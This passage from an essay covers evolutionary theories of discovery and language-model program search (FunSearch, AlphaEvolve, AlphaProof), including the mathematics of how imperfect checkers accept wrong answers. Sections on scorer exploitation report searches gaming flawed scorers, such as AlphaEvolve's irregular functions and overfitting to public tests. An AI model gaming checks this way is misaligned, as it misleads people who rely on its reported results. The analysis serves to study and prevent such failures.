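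Suppose a molecule has six carbon atoms, twelve hydrogens and one oxygen, for a mass of 100, and its spectrum has strong peaks at 57 and 71. These add up to 128, which is 28 more than the molecule's mass and suggests a ketone. Subtracting 28 from each peak leaves groups with masses of 29 and 43, which contain two and three carbon atoms. Six ketones have this formula, but only two have groups of these sizes, because the three-carbon group can attach by its end or its middle. A generator that uses the rule has to propose only those two structures, rather than every molecule with that formula.

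Moving knowledge into the generator this way raises the base rate of correct candidates and reduces the number of tests needed. But if a rule is wrong about an unusual molecule, the generator will never produce the correct structure, and even a perfect test cannot recover it.

### The objection that scientists don't guess blindly

DENDRAL was useful because its proposals were much better than blind ones, and the same seems to be true of scientists. Paul Thagard argued in "Against Evolutionary Epistemology" (1980) that the similarities between biological evolution and the growth of science are superficial. He wrote that "theories have people trying to make them better". Scientists propose hypotheses to solve particular problems, while mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs.

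Stein and Lipton reply that some guesses are blinder than they look. They borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a swindler who sends sports predictions to a list of gamblers. He tells half that a team will win and half that it will lose, then writes again only to those who received the correct prediction. If he starts with 1,024 gamblers, 32 will see five correct predictions in a row, although he knows nothing about sport. A scientist's wrong guesses may be hidden in a similar way, because she rejected them unconsciously, forgot them, or left them out when she wrote up a tidy argument for the right one.

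Stein and Lipton accept that hidden wrong guesses cannot be the whole explanation, since it would be absurd to suppose that Kepler found his laws of planetary motion by sheer luck. They add that scientists rely on *heuristics*, meaning anything that restricts the guesses people make. For example, a chemist trying to explain how a compound behaves starts with explanations that worked for similar compounds. They compare such heuristics to a half-wing, which could not have let an animal fly but may have survived because it helped to trap insects, and which later made a wing possible. Similarly, a heuristic that survived because it solved earlier problems can guide guesses about new ones.

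This leaves the question of how someone found the heuristic. Perhaps another heuristic led to it, but Stein and Lipton argue that the series must eventually end in a blind guess or in something inborn. They leave inborn heuristics to biology. They reject the argument that these are blind too because natural selection produced them, since it would make all human thought count as blind no matter how people think. They argue that most scientific heuristics are learned, because these heuristics differ between fields and change much faster than genes do.

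They answer Thagard's point about people's aims by arguing that wanting to solve a problem either has no effect on which hypotheses someone produces or restricts them. If it restricts them, they count it as another heuristic. This makes their position hard to refute, because whatever guides a guess is a heuristic by definition. Their claim that the series usually ends in blind guesses is more substantial, but they support it mainly with general arguments and Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions. Kronfeldner concludes that evidence for hidden blind guessing is lacking.

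Kronfeldner also thinks the half-wing is the wrong comparison. A half-wing limits what can evolve from it without making useful mutations more likely, whereas scientists' knowledge makes useful ideas more likely because they draw on whatever bears on their present problem. She calls this *coupling*, meaning that some of the same factors influence both which ideas appear and which survive. Kekulé, for example, used his knowledge of chemistry both to arrive at the benzene ring and to evaluate it.

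She admits that nobody knows exactly what happened in Kekulé's mind, but she finds the same pattern elsewhere. Experts usually do better than novices on problems that call for creative solutions. Even EURISKO, a program designed to make discoveries in many fields, needed a lot of specialist knowledge to avoid producing masses of nonsense. This is good evidence that knowledge makes useful guesses more common. It is compatible with Stein and Lipton's claim that the knowledge came from earlier trials, but it counts against calling the present guesses blind in the biologist's sense.

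### Degrees of blindness

Simonton tries to settle the dispute by treating blindness as a matter of degree. He measures it by how much the person knows in advance about whether an idea will work. This knowledge, v, ranges from 0 for complete ignorance to 1 for full knowledge, and an idea is blinder the closer its v is to 0. Watson's candidates for the arrangement of the DNA bases each had a v of about a quarter.

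He then combines v with two other numbers. One is the idea's usefulness, u. The other is the initial probability that the person will think of it, written here as g to keep it apart from the base rate. All three run from 0 to 1, and he defines

creativity = (1 − g) × u × (1 − v)

sightedness = g × u × v.

Simonton defines an idea as creative to the extent that it is original, useful and surprising, and as sighted to the extent that it is the obvious thing to try (g), works (u), and was known to work (v). When g = 0.5, u = 1 and v = 0.5, both measures equal 0.25. He concludes that an idea can be guided and blind at the same time.

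Kronfeldner objects to the phrase "degrees of blindness". For a biologist, blind variation is variation with no coupling, so blindness cannot come in degrees, although guidance can. Much of her disagreement with Simonton is about words. She notes that he accepts that existing knowledge guides problem solving, and she accepts that people usually cannot tell in advance which of their ideas will succeed.

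Simonton counts an idea as creative only if its usefulness was not fully known beforehand, so creative ideas are at least partly blind by definition. He acknowledges that this can make his theory look like a tautology, but answers that it also makes testable predictions. He supports the theory partly with the success of genetic algorithms, programs that vary candidate solutions at random and keep the better ones. Their success shows that blind variation can solve problems, but not that people solve them that way.

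### Whether a language model's proposals are blind

By Kronfeldner's definition, a language model's proposals are guided. When someone asks for a proof, the model's training on mathematical text makes some attempts far more likely than others, and mathematicians use much of the same knowledge to decide which proofs to accept. Generation and selection are even more closely coupled if developers have trained the model by rewarding answers that pass a similar check.

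Stein and Lipton's account may explain where this guidance comes from. Textbooks mostly contain proofs that people kept because they worked, and leave out the failed attempts that came before them. A model trained on textbooks therefore benefits from other people's trials. But people also preserve text for reasons unrelated to truth. A popular myth may appear in many more places than its correction, and training then guides the model towards the myth.

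The proposals are usually blind in Campbell's later sense of "unjustified", because nothing about how the model produces an answer guarantees that it is right. On Simonton's scale, v would be close to 0 for DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at Kalai's birthday. It would be higher for a question such as the capital of France. There is also evidence that larger models can estimate whether their multiple-choice answers are right, which suggests that v is sometimes well above 0. But Simonton defined v for a person's thinking, so applying it to a model assumes that the model's estimate of its own accuracy counts as knowledge.

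If one of the birthdays had been correct, it would have been what Simonton calls a lucky guess, an answer that comes readily and turns out to be right although nobody knew it would. He says a lucky guess is not yet knowledge, and that the guesser should find out why it worked.

Popper would treat a model's output as a conjecture like any other, which people could try to refute whether it was produced blindly or with guidance.

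A model that answers a single question supplies only variation in Campbell's scheme. Systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve add selection and retention by scoring the programs a model writes, keeping the best, and giving them back to the model to vary.

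## How search driven by language models works

To search for a program with a language model, someone supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and a scorer, which runs a candidate and gives it a number. The system then repeats a short loop, thousands or even millions of times:

```
store = {starting program, with its score}
repeat until the budget runs out:
    examples  = a few programs from the store, mostly high-scoring ones
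    prompt    = the examples, plus a request for a better version
    candidate = what the model writes in reply
    run the candidate
    if it runs and gives a valid result:
        add the candidate and its score to the store
return the highest-scoring program in the store
```

The loop drops candidates that don't run and seldom puts weak ones in a prompt. When the model happens to write a slightly better candidate, later prompts can include it, so small improvements add up.

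### FunSearch and cap sets

FunSearch, a 2023 Google DeepMind system, used this loop to search for large *cap sets*, an open problem in mathematics. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how the search worked.

The cap set problem concerns a grid on which every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. The grid has nine points in two dimensions and 3⁸ = 6,561 in eight. Three points are in a line if, in each coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of points with no three in a line, and the problem is to find the largest one. In two dimensions, the largest cap sets have four points, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to six dimensions.

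For FunSearch, the researchers wrote a fixed outline of a program that starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. The model wrote only the function that gives each point its priority, not the list of points. Any such function produces a valid cap set, so the score is the number of points in the set, and a bad function produces a small set rather than a false claim.

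The first function gave every point the same priority. If the program breaks ties in numerical order, it ends up with the 256 points that contain no 2, because any point with a 2 completes a line with two earlier points. The record in eight dimensions was 496 points, and FunSearch found a set of 512.

Anyone can check this set without trusting the program that built it. Any two points determine the third point on their line. Where the two agree in a coordinate, the third has the same value, and where they differ, it has the remaining value out of 0, 1 and 2. For (0,1) and (1,1), for example, the third point is (2,1). A set of 512 points contains 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs, so a computer has to work out the third point for each pair and check that it isn't in the set. This takes far less computation than searching a space that Romera-Paredes and colleagues put at about 3¹⁶⁰⁰ possibilities.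 The check proves that a cap set of 512 points exists, but it doesn't rule out a larger one.

The paper's results took on the order of a million samples from the model, and only 4 of 140 runs found a set of 512. The other runs cost money but didn't mislead anybody. At that success rate, someone would need about 24 runs for an even chance of finding a set of that size.

The store was more elaborate than the one in the pseudocode. FunSearch kept several separate populations, or islands, so that one early success couldn't take over the whole search. Every four hours it emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each with the best program from a surviving one. Within an island, it grouped programs that had the same scores on every test input and picked group i with probability

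Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T),

where sᵢ is the group's score and T controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. If T is 1, FunSearch is about 2.7 times as likely to pick a group that scores one point higher. T falls as programs accumulate, which concentrates the search on the best groups, and then jumps back up to give weaker ones another chance.

Reading the programs also helped the researchers improve the search. As the number of dimensions n grows, the size of the largest cap set grows roughly like Cⁿ, where C is a constant of at most 2.756. One program raised the lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers saw that its code treated certain groups of coordinates alike, so they restricted the next search to constructions with this symmetry and raised the bound to 2.2202. They might not have noticed the symmetry in a bare list of points.

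### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, kept the loop but enlarged almost every part of it. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model rewrites | one function, up to 10–20 lines | whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
| Time to score a candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors |
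| Samples from the model | millions | thousands |
| Scores | one | several at once |

AlphaEvolve's prompts can also include equations, research papers and the results of earlier runs. AlphaEvolve used two models, a fast one to produce many candidate programs and a stronger one to suggest better ones occasionally. To save time, it can give each program easy tests first and go on to harder ones only if the program does well.

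AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers, with 48 multiplications of single numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Treating a 4 × 4 matrix as four 2 × 2 blocks and using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. For the next 56 years, nobody found a method with fewer that works for real or complex numbers and also extends to larger matrices in this way.

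A search program found those 48 multiplications. The model wrote that program and improved it through 15 successive changes. The scorer ran each search program from many random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. The scorer also rounded the numbers in each method to multiples of one half, so that the method either gave the exact matrix product or failed.

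Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Some of the gains were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one, one more than the previous record.

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computers. A data centre wastes capacity when a machine runs out of memory but still has processor time to spare, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing a machine for each new job:

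score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. A machine with c = m = 0.5 scores −3. One with c = 0.2 and m = 0.8 scores −5.25, because the job would use up most of its memory and leave the processor idle. The rule only ranks machines that can already run the job, so a poor ranking wastes capacity but can't send a job to a machine that is unable to run it.

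Novikov and colleagues developed the rule in a simulator, tested it on recent workloads it had not seen, then introduced it throughout Google's data centres. They report that it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. Outsiders can check the 48 multiplications themselves, but they have to rely on Google's measurements for these figures.

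### What each part of the loop contributes

Researchers often study such systems through ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes five runs of each version of FunSearch on a problem related to cap sets. The full system found the complete solution, which has 3,003 vectors, in two runs. A version that put only the starting program in every prompt never found it, and neither did versions with a single island or without the fixed outline. This difference could easily be luck, but the full system also found larger sets on average.

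The team then replaced the language model with random edits to the code. Even after more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 vectors short. StarCoder, a freely available model, did much better. It also missed the complete solution, but it found sets large enough to improve the earlier lower bound on C. Knowledge of how people write programs evidently makes useful edits much more common, which fits Kronfeldner's argument that knowledge guides good guesses.

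AlphaEvolve benefited more from better models. Its results on matrix multiplication got worse when the team used only a small model, left background information out of the prompts, or never showed the model its earlier programs. These results are averages of three runs per version.

Neither team tested its system without the scorer, because the loop would then have no basis for choosing which programs to keep. The closest test is the version of FunSearch that never builds on its earlier programs. It still uses scores to pick the best program at the end, so its worse results suggest that scores also help by guiding the search.

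### AlphaProof

Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought FunSearch was unsuitable for proving theorems because it was unclear how to give a failed proof a useful score. AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, learns such a score from many pass-or-fail results. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues explain how in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025).

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a *proof assistant*, software that can check every step of a proof. At each stage, Lean displays what remains to be proved. A neural network takes this as input, suggests possible next steps, and estimates how far the proof is from complete. Lean tries the steps and rejects any that don't work. The search continues from the most promising positions and can return to earlier ones. A proof counts only if it passes Lean's *kernel*, the small program that does the final check.

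Each step subtracts one point, so a position seven steps from the end has a value of −7. If a position splits into two parts that need three and five more steps, its value is −5, the value of the longer part, rather than −8. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it favors splitting problems into parts of similar difficulty.

Lean's checks also help improve the generator. A language model translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Its network learned from the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. Even mistranslated problems were useful for training, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. After training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 search steps each, a rate early versions couldn't reach with far more steps. In FunSearch, the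 model stayed the same and only the prompts improved.

Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean. Several required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed hundreds of answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. It solved three of the five problems, including the hardest in the contest, after two to three days of extra training on variants of each. Another system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal, although they took far longer than contestants are allowed.

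### Verdicts and steering scores

AlphaProof uses two kinds of judgement. Lean gives a *verdict* on whether to accept a proof, and the network's estimate is a *steering score* that determines where to search next. In the cap set problem, the verdict is whether any three points are in a line, and the steering score is the number of points.

A wrong verdict can make people believe something false. Steering scores carry less risk because a sound check will still reject a bad answer, though a wrong score may waste time or cause the search to miss a good one. AlphaProof can therefore use a neural network's fallible estimates to guide its search without making its proofs less reliable.

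Graded scores help a search because they distinguish between better and worse failures. Someone trying to open a lock with four dials, each numbered 0 to 9, may need 10,000 attempts if they learn only whether it opens. If the lock also shows how many dials are right, they can turn one dial at a time and open it in at most 37. Similarly, a scorer that only reported whether a cap set had 512 points would have given the same result for every program in 136 of FunSearch's 140 runs. The search could not have favored a program that found 480 points over one that found 256.

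A graded score can still lead a search to a dead end. Small changes to a program that finds 480 points may never produce one that finds 512, even if small changes to a lower-scoring program could. Keeping several separate populations of programs, called islands, reduces this risk.

For some problems, programs can be scored, but there is no separate test of whether they succeed. FunSearch also wrote a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. On simulated sets of 100,000 items, the rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for "best fit", a standard rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. This is good evidence that FunSearch's rule works on similar items, but not proof that it works on others. When the same score guides the search and determines which programs are accepted, a program can be accepted because it exploits a fault in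 the scorer.

### Successors and replications

Báo Gia Lai's *AlphaEvolve của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey* reports that AlphaEvolve has improved more mathematical records, raising the lower bounds on five Ramsey numbers by one each. One of these numbers, whose lower bound rose from 60 to 61, is the size of the smallest group of people that must include either three who all know each other or thirteen who are all strangers to each other.

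Newer systems also combine search with formal proof. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题* that AlphaProof Nexus, which searches for proofs and checks them by computer, has solved nine previously unsolved problems. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) applies teams of AI agents and formal verification to quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes.

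Google DeepMind's Aletheia instead relies on a *model grader*, a language model used as a checker. One part of the system proposes a solution, a second looks for errors, and a third revises it. In December 2025, the developers tried it on 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Only 6.5% of its answers were useful, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*. On problems this hard, correct answers are probably rare, so even a fairly strict grader could pass more wrong answers than right ones.

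Other groups have built open-source versions of the search loop. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve among them. Another, described in *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's results on five of nine benchmarks. This suggests the method doesn't depend on Google's private software, although the comparison used AlphaEvolve's published figures rather than new runs.

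It is less clear how much the evolutionary part of the loop contributes. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared elaborate systems with two much simpler ones. On mathematical bounds, the simple and elaborate systems did about equally well when they searched the same space of programs, and the choice of that space mattered far more than the search method. This is hard to reconcile with AlphaEvolve's ablations, but those covered only two problems, which its developers chose.

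People make many of the decisions about what to search and how to score the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering unstated constraints and working out which scores would lead it to valid solutions.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four open-source systems, each with 100 rounds of search. On mathematical tasks, the winning program was typically only six steps from the starting one, and most of the search went into dead-end branches. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings, but changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score.

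Pelleriti and colleagues also rescored programs for programming contests on private tests that the search had not used. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that their gains on the public tests did not carry over to the private ones. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

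## What many attempts do to an imperfect check

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve succeed partly because they make thousands or millions of attempts. More attempts make them more likely to find a right answer, but also more likely to accept a wrong one if the check is imperfect.

### What extra attempts buy

If a generator has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts is right is

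1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

A generator that is right 1% of the time has a 63% chance of producing a right answer within 100 attempts, and a 95% chance within 300.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how *coverage*, the share of problems a model answers correctly at least once, changes with the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in open-source software, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt.

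Coverage usually grows more slowly than the average success rate suggests, because some problems are much harder than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed the results of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 128 mathematics problems from the MATH collection. The model solved the average problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

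A right answer among the attempts doesn't help unless someone can pick it out. With the same model on MATH, Brown and colleagues found that coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. They had no automatic check for these problems, so they chose the most common answer or the one that a scoring model rated highest. A majority vote misses a right answer that appears only five times in 10,000 attempts, and even the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

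Coverage on MATH may also overstate what a model can do, because only the final answer counted, and a model can reach it by luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the Llama model's solutions that reached correct final answers on easier problems, and judged that over 90% used sound reasoning. They don't report doing the same for Pythia-160M, a tiny model whose coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% to 57% over 10,000 attempts.

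### How wrong answers accumulate

When a generator cannot solve a problem, all its candidates are wrong, and the checker accepts each of them with probability f. The chance that it rejects all N is (1 − f)ᴺ, so the chance that it accepts at least one wrong answer is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

If f is one in a thousand and the generator makes 1,000 attempts, this is 63%.

Now suppose the generator is given 2,000 problems. It solves half of them with probability 0.1 per attempt and can never solve the other half. The checker accepts every right answer (s = 1) and one wrong answer in a thousand (f = 0.001). The generator works on each problem until a candidate passes or it runs out of attempts.

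On a solvable problem, each attempt has a 0.1 chance of producing a right answer that passes and a 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 chance of producing a wrong one that passes. Of the answers accepted for these problems, 0.1 / 0.1009 = 99.1% are therefore right, however many attempts the generator makes. On the unsolvable problems, every accepted answer is wrong. Together these give

precision = 0.991A / (A + B),

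where A = 1 − 0.8991ᴺ is the chance of accepting something on a solvable problem, and B = 1 − 0.999ᴺ is the chance on an unsolvable one.

| Attempts allowed per problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 98% |
| 10 | 649 | 16 | 98% |
| 100 | 991 | 104 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 991 | 641 | 61% |

The first hundred attempts find nearly all the right answers. The next 900 add 537 wrong answers and no right ones. The checker is equally strict throughout, but by the later attempts the solvable problems have been solved, and every remaining attempt goes to a problem the generator cannot solve.

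If all the problems were equally hard, precision would not fall like this. Iyengar proves that the chance of ending up with a right answer is then

[ps / a] × [1 − (1 − a)ᴺ], where a = ps + (1 − p)f.

The first factor is the precision of a single attempt, and the second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt. More attempts raise only the second factor, so the chance of success can't exceed the precision. Iyengar also proves that false acceptances reduce the chance of success by at most N × f, compared with a checker that never accepts wrong answers. With f = 0.001 and ten attempts, the reduction is at most one percentage point. An imperfect checker can work well as long as N is much smaller than 1/f.

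False acceptances can raise the number of problems solved. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) simulated checker errors for a method that works on one problem until an attempt passes, with all problems sharing one budget of attempts. With a medium-sized budget, some false acceptances helped because they ended work on hard problems and left more attempts for others, but the user also received the wrong answers.

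### Weak and strong generators

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) investigated whether a weak model can match a strong one by trying many times. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. Each task comes with a few tests, and other researchers later added many more. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval, and 50 on MBPP, then ran the programs that passed the original tests on the larger set. One task, for example, asks for the positive numbers in a list. One model's program returned those numbers but cut off everything after the decimal point. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

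The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Some weak models' passing programs were right less often than the first attempts of GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model. Such a model cannot catch up by making more attempts, because they don't help distinguish its right programs from the wrong ones that pass.

Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the fraction of passing programs that are wrong, which is 1 minus the precision. This differs from f, the fraction of wrong programs that pass. A weak model writes fewer correct programs, so a larger fraction of its passing programs are wrong even when f is the same.

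Iyengar measured f itself and found that it rises with a model's ability. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are probably subtler, like those of a speaker who proposes only factors with the right last digits. The earlier study measured something different, although Iyengar presents this finding as a replication of its result.

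Both findings can be true. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs. Then 88% of its passing programs are right. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs, 97% of its passing programs are right. The strong model's wrong programs pass far more often, but it writes so few of them that its passing programs are still more likely to be right.

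Anyone who replaces a generator with a better one should therefore measure f again. Iyengar found the same effect with 19 models that scored solutions to mathematics problems. For 16 of them, a larger Llama model's wrong answers reached a fixed pass mark more often than a smaller one's. When Iyengar set a separate pass mark for each Llama model, so that 90% of its right answers passed, the difference disappeared. Most of these data come from older models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o, so the exact rates may not apply to the best models of 2026.

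Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of attempts when wrong answers do harm. They gave each model one point for a right program and subtracted a penalty for a wrong one that passed the check. With a penalty of four points, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though they treated computing as free. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to use the model.

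They explain this with a simple model in which tasks are either easy or hard. By their figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. Llama writes a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first attempt, there is a 56% chance of accepting a correct program and an 11% chance of accepting a wrong one. If the tests reject the first two programs, the task is almost certainly hard. The third attempt then has a 15% chance of giving a correct program that passes and a 21% chance of giving a wrong one that passes, so a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than correct. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts.

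The best number of attempts was much higher for the Code Llama and Command families, especially when the penalty was small, because the share of wrong programs among those accepted grew much more slowly with extra attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for the difference.

### Searches that find the scorer's faults

The formula 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ treats false acceptances as chance events with the same probability on every attempt. A search that maximises a score makes them more likely in two ways.

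Picking the highest score favours overrated candidates. If 1,000 programs are equally good but the scorer makes random errors with a standard deviation of one point, the top program will score about 3.2 points too high on average, because it had the largest upward error.

Second, the search can build on a mistake in the scorer. If a candidate gains points because of the mistake, variations that exploit it more fully score higher still, so the search gradually moves towards candidates that the scorer misjudges. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to cheat. *NOVA* (2026) describes a similar danger in systems that learn from accepted results, where a false acceptance influences what the generator produces next, so the error can return and grow stronger.

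In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner report what they call a "cheating phenomenon" of this kind from their work with AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It affected the first problem they tried, which concerns how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself. The scorer numerically estimated the areas under curves on which the score depended. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a very irregular one for which the estimates were badly wrong.

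The resulting scores were impossibly high. Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411, so a false record was easy to recognise. On a problem without a known limit, people could have mistaken it for a discovery.

The four mathematicians did not repair this scorer. They write that they would now allow only step functions, which consist of flat pieces of fixed width, because this worked on related problems. A computer can find the area under such a function by adding up rectangles, so an irregular curve can't make it miscalculate.

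They also mention scorers that check a condition at a limited number of points when it should hold everywhere. A function that must never be negative, for example, can pass such a check and still dip below zero between the points. In other cases the scorer relied on a cheap language model that gave unreliable answers.

### Making the final verdict more reliable

A search needs a fast scorer to rank its many candidates, but a slower, stricter check can decide which to accept, because only a few need a final verdict. For one problem about functions, Georgiev and his colleagues compared a fast scorer that used ordinary rounded numbers with a slower one that used exact fractions. Exact arithmetic prevents a candidate from winning through rounding errors, but it doesn't fix other faults in the scorer. A scorer that checks a condition at only 1,000 points, even exactly, can still accept a candidate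 that violates the condition between those points.

Some candidates are only approximately right. When AlphaEvolve looked for ways to fit spheres around a central one, it received a penalty equal to the total overlap between the spheres. Rounding usually keeps the penalty from reaching exactly zero, and a low penalty alone doesn't prove that an exact arrangement without overlaps exists. The mathematicians therefore brought the penalty below about 10⁻²⁰, which was small enough to prove that one does.

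Another safeguard is to repeat a calculation by a different method. For a problem about overlapping triangles, the mathematicians calculated the total area with geometry software and checked it by sampling many points. But the sampled points may happen to favour the claim. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes the use of AI agents in economic theory, warns about numerical checks run only once, with a single set of random numbers. It also warns that a proposer and a checker may rely on the same false lemma.

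Asking more language models to judge an answer can fail for this reason. Iyengar found that at least six of eight model graders accepted a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. Nine verdicts did help on a set of graduate-level science questions, where the graders shared fewer mistakes.

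A *held-out check* uses tests that were not used in the search, like the private programming tests that Pelleriti and colleagues used to detect overfitting. In the example with 2,000 problems, suppose a held-out check accepts all the right answers and rejects 90% of the wrong ones. After up to 1,000 attempts per problem, it would leave 991 right answers and 64 wrong ones, raising precision from 61% to 94%.

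This works only if the held-out tests can catch what the first tests missed. More tests with whole numbers would not have exposed the program that cut off decimals. The held-out check also loses much of its value if the search continues whenever it rejects a candidate, because the two checks then act as one checker with f = 0.0001. After 10,000 attempts on an unsolvable problem, the chance of accepting a wrong candidate is back to 63%.

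The strictest final check is usually a formal proof. AlphaEvolve found a general way to construct certain sets of points in three dimensions. Deep Think, another Google system, derived a formula for the size of these sets, which the mathematicians compared with the sizes of several actual sets. AlphaProof then turned the argument into a proof that Lean accepted. In four dimensions, the argument was too difficult for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare against, so the mathematicians had to check the proof by hand.

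When no formal proof is available, it may still be possible to make a fallible checker stricter. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested a method that divides a solution into parts, looks for errors in each, and confirms them in a second step. The method rejected more of the wrong solutions when it divided them more finely, but only up to a point.

A stricter check also rejects more right answers, which matters most when there are few attempts. Iyengar studied a model grader of software repairs. With one attempt per fault, using the grader lowered the share of faults repaired from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected good repairs and there was no second attempt. Iyengar's planning method used no grader for one attempt, a lenient pass mark for two and a stricter one for four or more. The method counts a wrong repair and no repair as equally bad, so someone who would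 be harmed by a wrong repair might want the grader even for a single attempt.

Finally, researchers can report how many attempts they made, because a reader who sees only the winning answer cannot tell whether the check was good enough for that many attempts. To keep the chance of a false acceptance on an unsolvable problem below 1% over 1,000 attempts, f has to be no more than about one in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence by trials alone would require the checker to reject about 300,000 wrong candidates in a row.

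The number of attempts alone may not be enough to interpret a success. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) points out that success within N attempts means different things for independent attempts and for attempts that refine earlier ones. Researchers may also leave out failed runs, or not know about the failures of other teams working on the same problem.

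## How proof checkers work and what they leave to trust

Lean, the proof assistant that AlphaProof uses, almost never accepts an invalid proof, but in July 2026 it accepted one about a famous open problem. Four months later, mathematicians used Lean and several other checkers to verify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was too long for anyone to read.

"How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof" (1998), by the computer scientist Robert Pollack, divides the problem of trusting such a proof into two questions. The first is whether the proof follows the rules of the formal system, which a machine can decide. The second is whether the formal statement means what its author claims, which people have to judge for themselves.

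### From a short script to elementary steps

To use a proof assistant, someone writes a statement and a proof of it in a formal language. Translating ordinary mathematics into such a language is called *formalisation*. This Lean theorem formalises the contest problem about 8051:

```
theorem factors : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8051 := by
  refine ⟨83, 97, ?_⟩
  decide
```

The first line is the specification, which states that there are natural numbers a and b, both greater than 1, whose product is 8051 (∃ means "there exist" and ∧ means "and"). The second line gives 83 and 97 as candidates, with a question mark for what remains to be proved. The third is the command for Lean to prove the rest by calculation.

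The commands `refine` and `decide` are *tactics*, programs that build parts of a proof. A large part of Lean runs the tactics, fills in what the author left implicit, and produces a complete proof in elementary steps. Here the steps amount to the following:

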